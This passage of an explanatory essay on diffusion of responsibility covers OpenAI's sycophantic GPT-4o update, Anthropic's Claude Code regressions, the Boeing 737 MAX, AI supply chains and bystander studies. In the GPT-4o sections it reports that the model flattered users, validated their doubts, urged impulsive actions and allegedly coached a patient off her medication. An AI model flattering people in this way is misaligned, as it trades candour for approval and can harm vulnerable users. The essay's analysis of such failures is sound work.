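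The A/B test was a poor check on this particular update. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all of these. OpenAI had also just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by being less candid would therefore look like an improvement, much as the Bing bug did when people had to search more. The test may have measured what users liked quite accurately, but OpenAI also needed to know whether the answers they liked were good for them.

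Only the least formal check picked up anything. Before each launch, experienced staff talk with the new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them reported that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific objection from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A named fault that the company's own rules discourage is harder to dismiss than vague unease. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, since OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but they give different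 impressions of how clear the warning was.

They agree about the decision. OpenAI considered whether its testers' subjective judgement was reason enough to hold back an update with good test results, and launched it because the trial users had responded well. It later described this as "the wrong call". Like Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch, the testers had a professional judgement but lacked the data to persuade the decision-makers. They could hardly have produced such data, since OpenAI had no finished test for the fault they suspected.

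### The rollback to an earlier version

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious effects, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

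By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's messages) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback undid only the latest update, restoring a version from late March known inside OpenAI as GG. OpenAI called GG more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

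The company promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

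The software developer Willison (2025) criticised OpenAI's first statement as "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one, comparing it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. Most of OpenAI's promises would help it judge a merged model better. However, OpenAI did not promise to compare a new version with anything older than its predecessor. Such a comparison might have raised doubts about GG.

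### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. The same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before OpenAI released HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises. If it did contribute, most of the harm must have come from the versions before and after HH, because HH was available for only a few days.

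OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, which some users disliked and found cold. It restored GPT-4o after paying users said they preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. The trial users' liking for HH was therefore probably not due to chance. Some people do want a warmer chatbot, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to provide one. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

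The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted a petition in February to coordinate twelve cases, including the Raines'. The *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, describes them as arising from GPT-4o. By August a judge had approved lead lawyers for the cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). A federal judge has let a separate wrongful-death case go ahead without waiting for them. He noted, the Daily Journal reports, that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendants knew about.

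In October 2026, the family of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports their claim that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days. She died in February, a day before OpenAI removed the model from the app.

Eight states filed their own suits on 14 October. They allege, but have not yet proved, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage people to trust it, and that the company misled the public about safety (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

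The plaintiffs dispute that the chatbot's agreeableness was an accident. In their filing with the Superior Court of California, lawyers for the first group allege that OpenAI designed the product to create psychological dependency, citing its persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and constant availability. The plaintiffs object to the whole product, not only the April 2025 update that OpenAI says went wrong, so their case doesn't depend on which adjustment made the chatbot more flattering.

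### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a tool in which Claude reads, writes and runs code for a programmer. In March 2026, users began to report that it had become worse. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic had not changed the model itself, and developers who used Claude directly through the company's programming interface were unaffected.

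| Change | In force in 2026 | Reason | Result of checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Waits so long that the screen seemed frozen | Slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks |
| Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Quicker and cheaper return to an old session | Passed code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by staff |
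| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Wordy answers from a new model, Opus 4.7 | No decline in several weeks of internal testing |

Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it answers. More thinking generally gives better results, but it takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. Anthropic knew that the lower setting would reduce quality somewhat. It explained the change in a message inside the product, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, but Anthropic reversed the change after customers said they would rather start with the higher setting and lower it for simple tasks.

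The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic also temporarily caches a copy of each conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long pause the copy is gone, and the system has to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which the next message after such a pause in a conversation of 900,000 tokens (fragments of text) uses up a significant part of a customer's allowance.

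Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Claude continued with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some customers' allowances ran out unusually fast.

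Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder for staff to reproduce. One concerned how an internal version queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. The interaction between the changes hid the harm but did not create it. Finding the cause took more than a week.

The third change told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, the steps in which it runs a command or edits a file. It also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic reports that this instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". It does not mention such a combination for either of the other two changes.

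### Why the symptoms looked like a general decline

Each change affected a different share of users over a different period. In late March, a programmer who returned to a session from the day before might find that Claude had forgotten its plan, while a colleague who started a new session might notice only shallower reasoning, or nothing. Their complaints did not point to a common fault, and Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

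In an independent audit, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found Claude had become more likely to edit code before studying it, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely fit Anthropic's explanation, although Anthropic did not confirm every claim in the audit. Logs like these are good evidence that something changed, but it is hard to tell from them whether there was one cause or three.

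Anthropic's dates show that the three changes were never all in force at once, although InfoQ describes them as overlapping. The first two overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, when a user who resumed an idle session could have had a model that reasoned less and also lost its earlier reasoning. The third began six days after Anthropic fixed the bug that lost earlier reasoning, so only users who had not installed the fix could have had that bug and the third change together. Few users, if any, therefore experienced all three changes together, and most of what Anthropic calls the aggregate effect was an effect on the complaints as a whole.

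Some users doubted parts of Anthropic's account. One suspected that the company had deleted old reasoning to save itself money and that reducing delays was an excuse. Anthropic's post mentions delays and the user's cost, and deleting reasoning could reduce both as well as the company's costs. Another user claimed that the instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after 20 April. InfoQ treats this as confirmed, but the evidence it reports is the user's description and a workaround that improved the results. A workaround could help even if Anthropic had removed the word limits.

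### Using ablation to find a change's share

Anthropic found the effect of the word limits by ablation, which means removing part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Staff removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations than they had used before release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately. It did not name the evaluation or give a margin of error. A drop that small is easy to miss because detecting it takes many tasks. If it were from 80% to 77% of tasks completed, reliable detection would take about 2,900 tasks per version of the prompt, assuming each version was tested on a different random set.

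Ablation suits a system prompt because staff can delete a line and rerun the tests within hours or days. Doing the same for GPT-4o would have meant retraining the update without the ratings signal, then again without the memory changes, and so on. This may be one reason OpenAI's explanation of the update remained tentative.

Ablation can also mislead when changes interact. In the made-up business plan example, removing either new signal restores the candid answer, so each appears responsible for the entire reversal. Now suppose that each signal favours flattery by 0.4 instead of 0.2. Either one alone then outweighs the primary signal's 0.3, so removing just one leaves the flattering answer ahead. Neither signal would appear responsible, although together they caused the entire reversal.

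One solution is to average a change's effect over every order in which people could have introduced the changes. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised this method for sharing out the gains of cooperation. It assigns each signal half of the reversal in both versions of the example. However, it requires testing every combination of changes, which already means eight versions for three changes. Equal shares in the effect don't imply equal fault, because one team may have had good reason to foresee the problem while the other had none.

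Anthropic has said it will continue ablations on its system prompt and run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the prompt. Removing a line from the complete prompt shows its effect in combination with all the others, including those added later, so regular ablation could catch an instruction that was harmless when approved but no longer is. Anthropic also built tools to make prompt changes easier to audit. Any change that might reduce intelligence will now go through a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

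In response to the bug, the company will also have more employees use exactly the version that customers have, and it will improve its automated code review. When staff reran that review on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had access to the other relevant code, while Opus 4.6 missed it. The bug lay where three parts of the system met, so a reviewer who looked at only one part had little chance of seeing it.

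### Does diffusion of responsibility explain these cases?

Diffusion of responsibility explains less of the GPT-4o case than the history of separate adjustments suggests. Combining the adjustments may have produced the fault, but people then examined the finished model, some of them objected, and OpenAI decided to launch it anyway. That decision is identifiable, even though the public does not know exactly who made it. OpenAI writes "we" throughout, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that Turley was overseeing the update without saying that he gave the final approval. This does not settle who should take the blame, but the people who approved the launch could not say that the small adjustments had hidden every warning sign.

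The missing test for sycophancy looks more like a failure spread across several groups. One group had written a rule against the behaviour, another was researching related problems, and the launch reviewers used the tests they had. But a sycophancy test was already being developed, and OpenAI could have waited for it or given its testers' judgement more weight in the meantime.

The account explains the harm in the Claude Code case even less well. Anthropic chose the lower reasoning effort openly, with some knowledge of the downside, and the bug would have hurt users even without the other changes that spring. The word limits are the only change that Anthropic says did harm in combination with others. The evidence, however, was widely spread, because each user saw a fragment of the problem and no single complaint was enough to identify its causes.

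This affected how long the problems lasted. OpenAI began its rollback four days after it started to release HH. Anthropic also withdrew the word limits after four days, but took 15 days to fix the bug and 34 to restore the higher reasoning effort. A merged release exposes everyone to the same fault at once, so it is easier to notice and undo, but harder to trace to a particular change. Staggered changes are easier to reverse individually, but their symptoms are harder to tell apart. Two cases can't establish a general rule, especially since absurd flattery is easier to recognise than slightly shallower reasoning.

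The two cases are also unlikely to be typical, because both became public after users complained loudly. A combination of changes that harmed people without annoying them might never lead to a published investigation. HH came close to being such a case, since the people who tried it in the A/B test liked it.

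## How do automation and organisational boundaries hide the whole effect?

People who used ChatGPT or Claude Code could see that the answers had got worse. In many systems, nobody can see when the results get worse. Software may complete the harmful step without showing the case to anyone, or the people who would recognise the harm may work for a different organisation from those who made the change.

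### What an automated layer removes

Suppose the bank that refused the nurse still employed clerks to prepare its loan files, and told them to enter the standard value whenever an applicant had a gap in her employment. The clerk who handles the nurse's file reads that she was looking after her father, then enters a value that lowers her score by 15 points. Most clerks would follow the instruction, but if there were even a 2% chance that a clerk would question the rule on each such file, there would be about a 98% chance that someone questioned it within the first 200. A program enters the same values in seconds, and it flags nothing unless a programmer foresaw the problem and wrote a check for it.

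This calculation overstates how likely the clerks are to notice a problem. It assumes they are as alert on the hundredth file as on the first, but people who have applied a rule a hundred times tend to stop thinking about it, as NASA's engineers grew used to eroded O-rings. Even so, manual work includes many unplanned inspections. Nobody budgets for these inspections, so a firm that compares the cost and accuracy of clerks and software is unlikely to take their loss into account.

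Putting a person back at the end of the process lets them see only part of the whole effect. The loan officer sees the nurse's score but not the reason for the gap in her employment. People also tend to defer to a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias. *No One to Blame* (2026) classifies the conditions that defeat accountability for AI, and includes automation bias because it removes what moral reasoning requires. An officer who does little more than confirm a score may still take the blame for it, becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

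### What a boundary between organisations removes

A boundary between organisations can prevent people from knowing what others have changed, from reversing the change, or both. If the vendor tells the bank that it has retrained the scoring model, the bank knows about the change but can't restore the old model, which runs on the vendor's servers. If the vendor doesn't tell the bank and the new model scores everyone eight points lower, the bank could compensate by lowering its pass mark, but it doesn't know that it needs to.

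*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a firm that uses an AI system may not know about risks its suppliers created. The suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' products interact, and appear only once the system is in use. Disclosure rules could deal with commercial secrecy but would do much less about the other two problems, because suppliers can't disclose risks they haven't discovered.

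Departments within one firm, or offices within one regulator, can know as little about one another as separate companies do. The Boeing 737 MAX is an unusually well documented example.

### How MCAS grew

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

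The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software to a decision in 2011. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete with Airbus, so it put larger, more efficient engines on its existing 737. The old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing had to mount the new ones further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, requires a tight high-speed turn as a test. In that turn, pilots felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have stayed smooth. MCAS dealt with this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the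 tail, to bring the nose down.

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. That was enough at high speed, where a small movement has a large effect. Boeing later found that the aircraft also tended to pitch up at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover that case and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. The team's chairman asked whether poor communication helped to explain why nobody had dealt with the consequences of changing MCAS from a "relatively benign system" to a "much more aggressive" one.

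Both limits applied to a single activation. If the pilots corrected the aircraft and the sensor still indicated a high angle, MCAS could activate again. The limits therefore had the same weakness as a moving baseline. The FAA's preliminary review of the aircraft (2020) lists these repeated commands as the second safety issue, after reliance on a single sensor.

### Which documents kept up with the change

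Boeing's senior managers on the MAX programme approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not consistently update some of the documents submitted for certification to reflect it. Two were especially important: the functional hazard assessment, which rates how serious each function's failure would be, and the system safety assessment, which examines whether the design guards against such failures well enough. No one evaluated how the new version might affect the flight deck or identified the extra work it could give the crew.

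Boeing did keep one internal document up to date, its requirements sheet for MCAS, which reached Revision D on the day of the approval. The House staff cite this sheet for the result of a 2012 simulator test. The test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an erroneous MCAS activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never gave this result to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots.

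Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The difference matters because engineers rate a failure partly by how the crew will probably respond. A dangerous failure can count as a moderate one if the analysis assumes a pilot will promptly correct it. The test took place more than three years before the redesign was complete, so the managers who approved a stronger MCAS already had a company record of trouble with an earlier version.

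The FAA's rules did not require anyone to examine the whole aircraft. Under its Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must reassess only the parts it has changed and the areas they affect. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The international team concluded that the MAX programme had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for "discrete changes" but did not adequately address cumulative effects, system integration or human factors. The team also found no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function in the documents sent to the FAA. It recommended that evaluators consider every change in the context of the whole aircraft and put more effort into changes with larger effects.

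### What the regulator and the pilots knew

Several groups within the FAA had a part in approving the MAX. One office did certification work and oversaw the Boeing employees who do such work on the FAA's behalf. The office delegated a high proportion of the approvals, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key parts of the aircraft. Another group examined Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond, and a separate board evaluated Boeing's proposed pilot training.

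The FAA as a whole knew that MCAS existed, but according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, information about it arrived in fragments and went to "disconnected groups", none of which could easily see what it implied. The review team believed that if the technical staff had known the details, the FAA would probably have required a formal paper on this new use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

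Training suffered more directly. Hours after its managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual, saying it would operate only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. As a result, the training board was not fully aware of the function and could not properly judge whether pilots needed to learn about it. Boeing had already dropped the idea of a separate MCAS warning light, which would have shown pilots that the system existed. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a safety bulletin and the FAA issued an emergency directive, but neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing explained it to airlines on 10 November, twelve days after the crash.

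Some of this was deliberate. A major aim of the MAX programme was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch without simulator training. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new could bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which earlier 737s already had, while still calling it MCAS internally. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

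Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name, and had called it new. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote its account, accepts that Boeing did not hide the system's existence. It objects to how Boeing described MCAS, but leaves open whether the later omissions were deceptive or just bad judgement. The minutes are evidence against bad judgement as the explanation, at least for the description. They also make the MAX a less pure case of diffusion than it first appears, because a few people saw what a fuller description might lead to and preferred to avoid it. Organisational boundaries made that easier, since no one outside the group could compare the two descriptions.

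### How reliance on one sensor passed review

Every 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. This apparently obvious error was easier to accept for someone who believed that MCAS could move the tail only slightly and that a pilot would recognise and correct a false activation within seconds. The redesign undermined the first belief, and Boeing's own simulator test had already cast doubt on the second. Removing MCAS from the manual then made it harder for pilots to recognise what was happening.

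The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, was best placed to put these facts together. Based on its interview with him, the House committee concluded that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review adds that Boeing had based the design on data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without checking in enough detail that they still applied. Unlike the vendor and the bank, Boeing had someone with authority over the whole system, but this did not help because the relevant facts had not reached him.

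*No One to Blame* treats accountability as impossible when responsibility is diluted within and between organisations. The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that this is too strong. Investigators used emails, minutes and database entries that Boeing had kept to establish who had made many of the decisions. But the work took the House committee 18 months, two dozen interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records. It followed 346 deaths, and no one will investigate a refused loan that thoroughly.

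### The accountability horizon

The FAA could demand documents from Boeing, but a company that builds software from other companies' services usually has no comparable right, and may not even know who all those companies are. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the supply chain beyond which a participant cannot see. Firms generally know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but often know nothing about the rest of the chain.

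One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service for universities. Suppose the software wrongly flags a student as an impostor. The university knows the monitoring company and may have heard that Amazon is involved, but it probably doesn't know who labelled the photographs used to train the system. Amazon may not know that anyone is using its service to judge exam candidates, or under what lighting. To assess the risk to the student properly, someone would need to know both how the model was made and what it is used for, and quite possibly nobody does.

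This differs from the difficulty Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996, when vendors typically assembled outside components into a finished product. Now the components are often services that their makers still control, and they exchange data as the product runs. The services involved can also vary from one use to the next. If one service detects a face, it may trigger a second that identifies the face and a third that raises an alarm, but otherwise the companies running those two services play no part. An investigator can't list everyone involved without knowing which route the data took in that case.

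The people who write the components do not necessarily see the whole effect as their problem. According to the summary in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Widder and Nafus's 2023 interview study of engineers found that modular work spreads responsibility along the chain, because developers take responsibility only for components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere. This is understandable, since an engineer who improves a face detector can test the detector but can't test every product that will use it. But if six engineers each answer only for their own component, nobody answers for the interactions that can arise in any of the 15 pairs of components.

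Interviews show how developers describe their duties, which may differ from how they act. An engineer who disclaims responsibility for downstream uses might still warn a customer about an obvious danger, but only if the engineer knows who the customer is.

### Updates from a supplier

Suppose a small firm sells hospitals an assistant that tells patients how to prepare for an operation. The assistant runs on a language model that the firm rents from a large supplier. In May the supplier updates the model to give shorter answers, which most of its customers prefer. The assistant still gives patients their arrival time, but it now sometimes omits the instruction not to eat beforehand, so some patients eat and the hospital has to postpone their operations. Neither the firm's record of changes nor the hospital's has an entry for May.

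A review threshold doesn't catch the supplier's update, because the firm reviews only its own changes. The supplier may well have tested the update carefully, but it compared it with the previous version across all its customers, and a few hospitals have little effect on that result. Once the firm traces the fault, it can't undo the update itself. It can return to the old version if the supplier still offers it, rewrite its own instructions, though the next update may disrupt them, or move to another supplier and test everything again.

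Cobbe and colleagues attribute the firm's weak position to its dependence on the supplier, which depends far less on any one customer and so can set the terms. Suppliers commonly reserve the right to change or withdraw the service at will. They also update their models regularly, and a customer may not see an update or may lack the means to reassess it. European data protection law does not necessarily match duties to this balance of power. It will probably treat the customer as chiefly responsible for personal data and the supplier as merely following the customer's instructions.

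Losses can also add up across suppliers. A product might pass each request through five services from different companies, each of which handles 99% of requests correctly. If their errors are independent and any one error spoils the result, the product is right about 95.1% of the time. If each company then releases an update that lowers its service's accuracy by one percentage point, no company measures a loss larger than that, but the product's accuracy falls to about 90.4%. Its errors almost double, from 4.9 to 9.6 per 100 requests.

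In practice, the total loss may be smaller than the sum of the separate losses, because one service may correct another's mistakes or two may fail on the same difficult requests. It can also be larger, because a service may behave unpredictably when it receives a kind of input that its makers never tested. Cobbe and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees for separate components may not hold for the combination. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore gives its customer only limited information about the customer's own product.

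### Auditing cascades

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), argue that auditors should examine these interactions directly. They call it a "cascade" when components affect one another in turn and their effects accumulate. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combination as a mental health crisis, and a language model then writes a response to the crisis. Although each component does roughly what its makers intended, the company ends up with a formal report about an employee who may just have had a bad afternoon.

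Auditors would have difficulty explaining this result with current methods. Many test a model alone, using standard sets of questions, and would leave out the database. Others test the finished product and could find that it exaggerates distress, but not which part to change. Neumann and Singh propose following data through the points where components meet and testing the system in different configurations. They would also trace which company controls each component, because an auditor who finds the cause needs to know who can fix it.

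They compare many AI supply chains to a blended soup. A cook can remove one ingredient from a salad, but if a soup tastes wrong, it may be impossible to tell which ingredient is to blame, and the fault may lie in the combination. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives more technical reasons for the same difficulty. The output of one AI system often becomes training data for another, sometimes in a loop, and different inputs can lead to the same output, so an investigator who has only the output can't trace it to a single source.

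The case for cascade audits so far rests mostly on argument. Neumann and Singh describe gaps in existing practice and directions for research, but do not report an audit of their own that found a harm other methods missed. It is also unclear how often cascades do serious damage. The audits could require considerable resources, particularly for AI agents that choose their tools as they work, because the auditor can't list the components in advance. Openness also carries a risk, because publishing the instructions that keep a model safe could help someone circumvent them.

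### How dividing the work can help

Dividing a system into parts can make it easier to trace faults and assign responsibility. If a firm records what passes between the 16 steps of a process, an investigator can check the middle record, rule out half the steps, and repeat, finding the first faulty step in four checks. A single large program with no such records might take weeks to search. A manager can also make a named person responsible for each part. If a supplier has promised in writing that its service will accept certain inputs and return certain outputs, a customer can show that it broke the promise.

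Automation has a similar advantage, because automated decisions can be rerun. The bank can run the nurse's file again without the standard value and see that she would have got the loan. It could do the same for every applicant it refused that year. Nobody can rerun a human underwriter's decision from two years ago, and the underwriter's own account of it may be sincere but wrong. Clerks might have been more likely to notice the rule, but the bank would have found it much harder to work out afterwards how many people the rule had harmed.

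*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* relies on this kind of separation when it recommends dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The firm using the system would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would take more account of the system's developers and integrators. Even the MAX case partly supports dividing responsibility. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object in principle to the FAA delegating work to Boeing's employees, provided the FAA stayed closely enough involved.

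These advantages are greatest when one part is faulty. The bank's records would show no faulty part, and rerunning the nurse's file helps only after somebody thinks of changing the standard value. The MAX did have assigned duties, with people in charge of the software, the hazard ratings, the manual and the training, and a chief engineer above them.

Widder and Nafus claim that modularity diffuses responsibility, while Hopkins and colleagues claim that AI supply chains lack the modularity needed to isolate failures. These claims seem to conflict, but they can both be right, because the first concerns the division of labour and the second concerns the behaviour of the product. Companies have divided the work into modules, which lets each developer attend only to their own, but the behaviour of the finished system can't be separated into the same modules. Developers can therefore use modular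 work as an excuse for not looking further, even though the system lacks the ease of repair that modularity normally brings.

Hopkins and colleagues nevertheless think people can change this, since people built the supply chains. The international team recommended that aircraft manufacturers have a safety group that is independent of the designers and has the authority to influence the design. A chain of separate companies has no obvious place for such a group. A customer with enough bargaining power could get part of the benefit through a contract requiring the supplier to announce each update and keep the old version running until the customer has tested the new one in its own product.

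## Do people feel less responsible when they share or delegate a decision?

Announcing an update protects people only if someone who reads the announcement thinks it is their job to respond. An employee may see that something is wrong and do nothing because several colleagues can see it too. Psychologists have studied this kind of inaction since the 1960s. More recently, economists have tested what people do when they can share a harmful choice or hand it to someone else. Most of these experiments measure behaviour. Fewer ask people how responsible they feel, and their answers do not always match what they did.

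### Bystanders to a seizure

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each of 72 New York University students in a separate room to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not tell what the others were doing. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

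The main comparison used 52 women, who differed in how many other people they thought could hear the victim.

| Other listeners | Participants | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In one experiment, every woman who thought she alone could hear someone having a seizure eventually reported it, but only eight of the 13 (62%) who believed four others were listening ever did. The groups were small, but many later experiments have found the same pattern, which psychologists call the bystander effect.

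Darley and Latané suggested three reasons why people are less likely to help when others are present. The bystanders share the duty to help, they share any blame for not helping, and each can assume that somebody else has already acted. The third reason is a belief about the facts, which someone could hold while feeling fully responsible for the victim. The experiment can't separate the three reasons, because adding listeners strengthens all of them.

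Darley and Latané's seizure experiment did not directly measure how responsible the students felt. The students said they had known that others were listening but that this had made no difference to what they did. They also ticked much the same thoughts on a checklist whatever the size of their group. Those who had not reported the seizure were hardly indifferent, since many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had not decided against helping but were still making up their minds. "Diffusion of responsibility" is therefore the researchers' explanation of the delay, and it may be right, but the students did not describe their own experience that way.

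A victim can be almost as likely to get help from a group as from one person, even when each member of the group is less likely to help. If each of n listeners has a probability P of helping, and they act independently, the probability that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. For five listeners with a 31% chance each, this comes to 84%, compared with 85% for a single listener. But help from the group was slower. Within 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a lone listener and no chance from a group of five.

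### Kitty Genovese and fights in the street

The research began after a man killed Kitty Genovese in Queens, New York, in March 1964. The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched for more than half an hour without calling the police. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, compared this story with the trial transcripts and other legal documents. They found no evidence that 38 people had watched the murder or that the witnesses had done nothing.

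Three of the trial witnesses had seen the attacker and Genovese together, but none reported seeing a stabbing. One shouted and scared the attacker away, and Genovese then got up and walked round the corner of the building, out of their sight. The second, fatal attack took place in a stairwell that none of the trial witnesses could see. A former police officer, who was 15 at the time, later swore that his father had telephoned the police after the first attack. The textbook version is therefore wrong, although some neighbours probably did behave badly, since the prosecutor said he had kept two witnesses out of court because their conduct might distract the jury. Manning and colleagues stress that the laboratory findings never depended on the story, so its errors do not undermine them.

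In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied 219 street-camera recordings of real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for example by making calming gestures, blocking a blow or pulling an aggressor away. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10%.

These results are compatible with the bystander effect. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four intervened, so roughly three-quarters did not. Philpot and colleagues say they did not test whether each person would have been more likely to help if alone. Their recordings came from city-centre streets, many of them near bars. The recordings had no sound, so the researchers could not count a shouted appeal as help.

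A victim is safer in a larger crowd if the extra people more than make up for each person being less likely to help. This requires bystanders to see the emergency, as they can in a street fight. Ten more loan officers would have done little for the nurse, because none of them could have seen what had lowered her score.

### When one person's refusal may change nothing

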